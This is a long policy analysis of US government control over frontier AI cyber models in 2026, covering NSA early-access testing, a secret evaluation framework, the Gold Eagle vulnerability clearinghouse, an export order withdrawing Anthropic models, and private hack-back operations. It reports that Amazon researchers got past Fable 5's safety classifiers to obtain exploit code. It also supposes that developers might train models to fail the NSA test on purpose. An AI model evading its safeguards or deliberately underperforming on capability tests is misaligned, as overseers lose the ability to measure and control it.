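The main objection is that the public learned of the arrangement from unnamed sources. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) describes a government securing access to frontier AI before the legal rules have caught up, and says Congress and allies will probably ask questions. Allies have a practical reason to ask, because Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries use Mythos to protect their systems, while its supplier also helps an agency that may want to get into some of those systems. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law,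 sees the rules for military AI coming increasingly from contracts rather than legislation, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). When a contract is classified, the public can't read the rules it contains.

Private contractors have long worked inside the NSA, so the presence of company staff is less unusual than it sounds. Engineers who know a model's faults could also prevent mistakes, such as using a password the model invented. But a firm whose employees help adapt a hacking tool shares some responsibility for what the tool does, even if they never choose a target. Anthropic declined to comment on the work because it is classified.

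The best-known response from Congress has been supportive. In May Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy. Congress has some leverage because it must approve the White House's $9 billion request for chips for the intelligence agencies. Members could make the money conditional on the NSA reporting how many flaws its AI models find and how many of those it keeps secret.

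## Executive Order 14409: a classified test and an unpublished framework

Anthropic and the government privately negotiated the NSA's access to Mythos, and their deal covered only Anthropic's models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a standing arrangement open to any developer. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then let the government try those models before other outsiders get them. The test is classified, and the White House has not published the rules for early access, although they are unclassified.

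### The draft Trump rejected

Mythos made the administration more interested in testing models. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to have the Pentagon test the safety of models that federal, state and local governments use. Under a draft executive order that month, the government would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access to new models before release. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to do "anything that's gonna get in the way of that lead", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Companies had also complained of overregulation, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes.

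The order he signed less than two weeks later cut the 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. It also gives the government's testers less time. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*).

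### Who decides what

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the decisions about models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, who can object but have no vote.

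Read literally, the director's "determination" is about where the threshold lies, though Rosen and O'Brien take it to include which models exceed it. The difference may not matter much, because an official who sets a secret threshold largely decides which models exceed it. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its model scored.

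Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to a covered model, for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The period is counted back from the release to partners, which can come much earlier than the public release that many accounts cite. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners two months before it announced a wider release of a similar model. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government access for only a few hours would still meet the order's terms.

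The order doesn't restrict what the agencies do with a model during those 30 days. They could measure how dangerous it is, or use it to search the software on foreign networks for flaws before any defender outside government has the same tool. The order leaves this to the framework, which is supposed to set "use" requirements along with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider theft. The public can't read the framework, and the most important unknown is probably whether its use requirements keep the NSA's testers apart from its hackers.

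The developer and the government then select the trusted partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure and promote "secure innovation". In April Anthropic had chosen its partners for Project Glasswing by itself. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements, for example if the developer wants to include a foreign hospital and the NSA does not. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Jam Kraprayoon, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a powerful model won't do much for a hospital with few security staff to use it.

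Under its final clause, section 3 cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, so agencies keep every power that other laws give them. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

The order rests on the president's general authority rather than a new statute, so a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If an agency kept a model for 40 days or leaked its details, the developer could sue only under some other law.

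Some models might not be covered by the arrangement at all. Developers use their most capable models internally first, often for months, and may never release some of them. The 30 days are tied to a planned release, so the government might never test a model that stays inside the company. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to consider such models explicitly. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

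### A framework for invited readers

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Two days later, a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official argued that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

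On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among the attendees. Forlini calls the document a draft, so it may not have been as final as the official suggested. Attending the meeting does not mean a company agreed to hand over models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, carries an account that names Google and five of the companies at the meeting as participants, but there is no official list.

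Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited didn't know the framework's contents. It was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, which matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models. The meeting covered open-source models, but nobody has said what the framework requires of them. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), their developers were largely left out of the preview. Early review would be most useful for these models because nobody can withdraw them after release. Unlike its larger rivals, a small developer that can't read the rules can't plan a release around them.

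Objections came from both parties and from outside Congress:

- Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI, as Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported the day after the meeting. Several senators wrote to ask for details of the framework.
- A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it.
- Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised the secrecy.
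- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 30 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two weeks later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

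### Should the test be secret?

There are good reasons to hide at least part of the test. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or because the tasks had spread across the internet, and a high score would then be weak evidence of real ability. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could also train its model to fail those tasks. Publishing the tasks might expose unrepaired flaws or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign networks. A published threshold would also give Chinese developers a target by showing them what level of skill the American government considers dangerous.

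These reasons are stronger for the tasks than for the threshold, which could be published without revealing the tasks. OpenAI publicly describes the level of hacking skill it treats as "High" or "Critical", and rivals can already see roughly how capable the leading American models are from the scores that companies advertise. Biden's order used a public threshold, 10^26 computing operations in training, so developers could work out for themselves whether a model was covered. That figure was a poor measure of hacking skill, and a threshold based on actual tests is better in that respect but much harder to check.

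Even a test run in good faith can misclassify a model by chance. Suppose the NSA gives each model ten attempts at a simulated attack and sets the threshold at four successes. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would miss the threshold about 17% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would reach it about 12% of the time. With a hundred attempts and a threshold of forty, the stronger model would miss it only about 2% of the time, and the weaker one would almost never reach it. The real test may be very different, but a developer that doesn't know the number of attempts can't judge whether chance explains its model's result.

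A developer also has no way to contest the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, so the harm may be small at first. It would grow if customers, insurers or other agencies started to treat covered models differently.

The NSA has its own interest in where the threshold is set. Its deputy director said in August that it wants access to all the models, and a lower threshold would bring more of them into the early-access scheme. There is no evidence that the director has set the threshold with this in mind, but outsiders could not tell if he had, and the officials he must consult can't overrule him. Bearman notes that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators. Giving a few of them security clearances would let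 them check the test while it stayed classified.

### What other testers publish

The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release, and it had already renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Executive Gov reported that developers often reduced or removed a model's safeguards for the tests so that CAISI could measure what the model could do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

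CAISI has published some of its work, including studies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross according to Gizmodo's summary, had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd (2026)), he supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

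CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but that was another Chinese model. The administration may be willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign models while keeping results for American ones private. It needs no new law to do so, because no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public results either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

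| | NSA benchmark | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | United States | United States | Britain |
| Recent published results | None; the process is classified | Some, on Chinese models | Some, on American and Chinese models |
| Formal effect of a result | Can make a model "covered" | None | None |

The British institute's report on Mythos explained why the model's failure in the industrial simulation didn't mean that such equipment was safe from it. A bare "fail" would have suggested that it was. A developer that receives only a label from the NSA has no such explanation to correct a first impression, and neither does a hospital deciding how worried to be about a new model.

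The institute doesn't publish everything, and it depends on companies for early access. Still, it has shown that a government can publish scores, methods and warnings about a dangerous model without revealing an exploit.

### Gold Eagle and the path of a reported flaw

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for the flaws that models find, together with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations don't interfere with each other's work, check that the flaws are real, and help distribute fixes in order of urgency. It can also look for flaws itself.

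The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-backed initiative for coordinating work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, on 14 July. The administration had not yet said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (the NSA's parent department) were managing it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it in the 2027 fiscal year.

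Suppose a bank uses an AI model to examine payment software and finds a serious flaw. The bank can report it through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosts for CISA. People who report flaws may stay anonymous, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Gold Eagle's software, which CISA and the Treasury introduced in August, helps staff confirm the flaw and match it with duplicate reports. CISA then tells the software's maker through VINCE. Validated information can also go to federal agencies and to companies that run the software or operate critical infrastructure. CISA planned to move its reports to a new version of the platform, VINCE-NT, by 17 November (CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*).

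Gold Eagle can't force anyone to write or install a patch. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. That would help overloaded maintainers. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering so much sensitive information in federal systems will attract attackers who want to steal it.

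An intelligence service could also use the reports, as critics of the European Union's reporting rules feared, and no clause in the order would stop an American agency from doing so. The flaw in the bank's payment software might remain for months while the maker works on a repair. If NSA staff saw the report in that time and knew that a foreign ministry used the same software, they might be able to use the flaw to break in. No public document shows whether the NSA's hackers can see Gold Eagle's reports.

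Two existing rules might limit how agencies use the flaws that companies report. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably adds little, because CISA is already telling the maker about the flaw and the published charter doesn't forbid an agency to use it in the meantime. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more promising. Agencies may use information that companies share under the Act only for listed purposes, mainly protecting systems, preventing serious harm and investigating certain crimes, and ordinary espionage is not among them. But Wiley advises companies to check whether their reports to Gold Eagle qualify under the Act, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The Act also would not apply if the NSA found the same flaw with its own copy of the model.

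Companies could ask for a contract term that bans offensive use of what they report. The government has a practical reason to agree, because participation is voluntary and companies could withdraw if a single misuse were exposed. China's ministries don't face that risk, because reporting there is compulsory.

An agency that helps to organise who scans which software for flaws learns which products nobody is examining. If it were keeping a flaw in one of those products secret, it would have a reason to leave that product unexamined.

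### Is the scheme licensing in practice?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the framework is in effect a licensing system. He bases it on events in June and July. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI went ahead the next day. Conner thinks any developer that had watched what happened to Anthropic would treat the next request as an order.

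He also worries that the administration could show favouritism by blocking one company's model while clearing a rival's, or by giving the Republican Party early access as a trusted partner and refusing the Democrats. The second example fits poorly with the order's stated purpose for trusted partners, which is to secure critical infrastructure. But the order creates no enforceable rights and the list of partners may be secret, so an excluded party might be unable to prove or challenge its exclusion.

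The administration's reply is in the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for refusal. Sacks's point about the 30 days also supports the administration, because a review that runs alongside a company's own final tests need not delay a release. OpenAI's broad launch came only 13 days after its limited one. The Congressional Research Service describes the cybersecurity provisions as "stopping short of formal licensing" and lists the opposite risk, that important developers will decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and no one has reported that it was threatened into doing so.

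The dates weaken Conner's argument in one respect. The export controls and the GPT-5.6 request both came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of how much pressure the government can apply without it. A framework with fixed steps and a 30-day limit could even protect developers from improvised demands, but only if they know the rules and can hold officials to them. At the moment, only the invited companies know the rules. The word "licensing" therefore fits what happened to OpenAI in June better than the order itself. It would be a clearer test if a company refused early access to a covered model and released it anyway, but no such case is public.

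Conner wants the government to keep the power to act, and accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. He proposes that Congress allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That would be closer to formal licensing than anything in the order. It would also give a developer a published reason for the decision and a judge who could reverse it, both of which the present arrangement lacks.

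## The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department relied on export control law, which it had previously applied to AI almost entirely by controlling chip sales.

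### Three days from release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange) block hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a user who got past them would probably get help only with routine work such as fixing bugs.

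Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the classifiers. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

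The two sides dispute what happened next. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he declined. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that in their first call, officials asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes but gave no details. Both accounts could be partly true if officials treated a failure to withdraw the model at once as a refusal.

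Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. American customers could legally have kept using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

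Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington that weekend, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

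The government kept a say in who could use Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with officials about access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### What the government explained

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't explain how they would use them or give evidence that they might. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could give only its "understanding" that the government was worried about a bypass.

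The bypass doesn't explain the whole order. It affected Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5, the less restricted version, away from vetted partners. A threat from Chinese and Russian spies also doesn't explain a ban on Canadians and Britons, unless officials feared that spies would pose as allied customers.

Anthropic also found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All of the models it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but a group of security leaders independently argued that such capabilities were available elsewhere, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, agreed that both the old and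 the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide to restore access and by what criteria. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited only the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks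 "now presented" by the models when he lifted the controls.

### How an export rule reaches a model on the internet

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes lists of controlled items, but it can also notify a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

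Lutnick cited two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in particular countries will get an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using the second power to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

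It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. If Anthropic shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Canada, because she could take the knowledge home. The deemed export rule fits an engineer who works directly with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But it applies only if the weights count as controlled technology. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded that control in May of that year.

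When a customer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only an answer. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members didn't think BIS already had that power.

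The government could reply that a customer might train a rival model on the answers to an enormous number of questions, so that access gradually transfers the technology. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably fail, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That could justify requiring a licence for exploit code, but it is a weak reason to stop a Canadian from using Fable 5 for unrelated tasks such as translating a letter.

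BIS has since regulated remote access in a more conventional way, through a published rule that applies to every supplier and identifies the countries concerned. Since 19 November, the rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). However, it controls chips rather than models. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

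### Notice, hearing and appeal

The law gave Anthropic no right to see the evidence or respond before the letter took effect. The U.S. Code largely exempts export controls from the usual federal rules on public notice, agency hearings and judicial review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House that an "is informed" letter doesn't require their approval, so the Commerce Department could make the decision alone.

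Under BIS's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who can refuse a hearing and whose decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. Kessler, the under secretary, would have been reviewing an action his own bureau took in a letter signed by his boss, and he would have had to give written reasons for his decision. Anthropic negotiated instead of appealing, and the controls ended after 18 days.

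Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. A court could probably still hear that argument despite the exemption from ordinary judicial review, which makes it harder to challenge an agency for poor reasoning alone. If the order rested on classified evidence, the government could show that evidence to the judge but not to Legion.

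### What allies lost

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Some companies had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop work mid-task. Customers who bought access through a large cloud platform lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic, which supplied the models to every platform. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

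The immediate harm to cyber defence was probably modest. Defenders still had older models, and most break-ins exploit basic weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without a frontier model. A longer interruption would do more harm, especially if attackers had a comparable model. Allies also now know that the United States can withdraw a model without consulting them.

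On 22 June, ten days into the shutdown, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). They urged organisations to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences. At the time, Anthropic's customers in all five countries could not use its best models for this.

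The warning was a forecast, and "months" is imprecise. Three days earlier, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had predicted that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old systems on a large scale, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Both forecasts could be right if models gain the necessary skill long before most attackers use it. If the shorter forecast is right, governments have more reason to keep powerful models from attackers, but also to let allied defenders use them.

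### Kimi K3 and the limits of restriction

An American licence requirement can't withdraw a Chinese model. On 16 July, about five weeks after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the full weights by 27 July. In the British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit writing, compared with 24% for the best previous open-weight model. It never managed to run code of its choice through the browser flaws, while the best closed models did so for about half of them. It got all the way through the simulated company network in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

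The exploit results suggest that restrictions on American models can still protect a lead. The network results are less reassuring. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but even a 10% rate would be useful to an attacker who can try many targets. At that rate, someone who attacked twenty networks as weak as the simulated one would have an 88% chance of getting all the way through at least one (1 − 0.9^20), if the attempts were independent. People often monitor real networks, which would lower the odds.

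Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which is a serious obstacle for a lone hacker but a minor one for a military intelligence service. Lutnick's letter was meant to stop the second kind of user. Such a service can also pose as an ordinary customer, as the Chinese-sponsored group did when it used Claude in 2025.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls won't keep frontier AI from reaching other countries, though Washington can regulate AI better at home. The history of American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s supports their argument. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even a control that eventually fails can deny countries a technology for months or years. An order like Lutnick's may gain some time,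 but defenders need the model to use that time, and in June they lost access to it along with everyone else.

### Emergency power and a decision by one department

There is a good case for an emergency power to withdraw a model. If someone found a bypass that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, weeks of public consultation might alert attackers to it and would give them time to use it. The developer would also be tempted to play down the problem to keep its customers. The government can reverse a mistaken withdrawal within days, unlike a successful attack on a hospital. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and Amodei called for mandatory testing by outsiders two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

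The June order shows what can go wrong when one department uses such a power without outside review. Nobody independent had to check first whether the bypass gave users anything that other models didn't, which was the most important question. The ban also covered some of the researchers Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had.

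An unexplained order against one company also invites suspicion about the government's motives. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. Trump said that someone working for a competitor had "turned Anthropic in". None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and the quick settlement suggests that officials wanted the model back. But because the administration hasn't published its reasons, it can't easily show that the order wasn't a punishment.

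Experts could have checked the order sooner without delaying it. For instance, the law could let the department withdraw a model immediately, but make the order expire after a week unless technical experts confirmed in writing that the bypass gave attackers a significant new ability. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. At the July hearing, members of both parties questioned the bureau's preference for enforcement over new rules. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

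### What dependent states can do

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it unrealistic for almost any other country to train its own. They recommend five steps:

- Plan for a sudden withdrawal. Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. They should store its weights at home and regularly practise switching to it.
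- Negotiate access between governments, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies.
- Pay for the ability to run and test models. They estimate tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic computing capacity, and tens of millions a year for testing and skilled staff. Small states could share the cost.
- Keep spending on patching, passwords and monitoring, which they think almost certainly buys more protection today than training a model.
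- Teach AI skills at school and university, and give experts reasons to stay, because many move to countries with more advanced AI infrastructure.

They also want producer states to preserve access for allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators when they restrict a model for everyone else.

In practice, two suppliers from different countries would mean one American and one Chinese, and many Western governments would hesitate to let a Chinese service examine their power grids. A stored open-weight model avoids dependence on a foreign service, and much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model available. But future open-weight models may be harder to get. In July, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those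 attackers use, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position.

Britain is an example of what a country can and cannot get by spending money alone. It has strong AI researchers and its own testing institute, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can therefore run and test capable models, but needs an agreement with Washington to be sure of access to the best ones. Such an agreement is hard to trust. The United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. An access agreement would reassure allies only if it removed the right Lutnick reserved on 26 June to change the list of approved users whenever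 he chose.

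## Private companies authorised to run cyber operations

An American company that breaks into a criminal's server normally commits a crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers. Some politicians and executives have long wanted to let companies "hack back", and some have proposed reviving letters of marque, which once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum from President Trump dated 12 August, allows a more controlled version, in which vetted companies may hack foreign criminal groups only on the government's behalf and with its written approval. Contractors have sold hacking tools to the government for years, and Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the NSA, but under the memorandum a company's own staff could carry out the operation.

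### From a proposal to an operation

The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center, which the White House describes as part of the Homeland Security Task Force. Two executive directors oversee it. The Attorney General picks one and the Secretary of Homeland Security picks the other. An operation would go roughly as follows:

1. A company passes checks on its skills, staff and premises, and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security.
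2. It gathers leads from businesses or public agencies, under commercial agreements that it must disclose to the centre.
3. It proposes an operation, using standard templates for the target and the plan.
4. Officials check that the plan won't interfere with the work of other law enforcement agencies, the State, Treasury and Defense departments, or the intelligence agencies.
5. The directors review the plan and give written approval and direction before the company acts.

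The company may secretly collect information from the group's systems, or disrupt or destroy those systems. Each director approves operations by their own department's personnel "after coordination with each other". It is unclear whether one director could block the other's operation, since coordination need not mean consent.

Neither director may approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The directors might still approve a plan with a small chance of killing a hospital patient, because the limit applies only to likely deaths. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone more senior may approve what the directors may not.

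A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hacking an American's computer, must stop, limit how much of the data it keeps and notify the centre, which tells the Justice Department. If a company comes to believe that an approved operation may kill someone, it must notify the centre immediately, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require it to stop. The programme's operating procedures could add that duty.

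The procedures must let the two departments require companies to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they would lose if they broke the rules. The departments can choose not to require one, so the law firm Steptoe, which describes the bond as optional for the government, is more accurate than Cybersecurity Dive, which reported it as mandatory. A million dollars is little to a large defence contractor but could be a serious obstacle for the "smaller, more agile" firms that the memorandum is also meant to attract.

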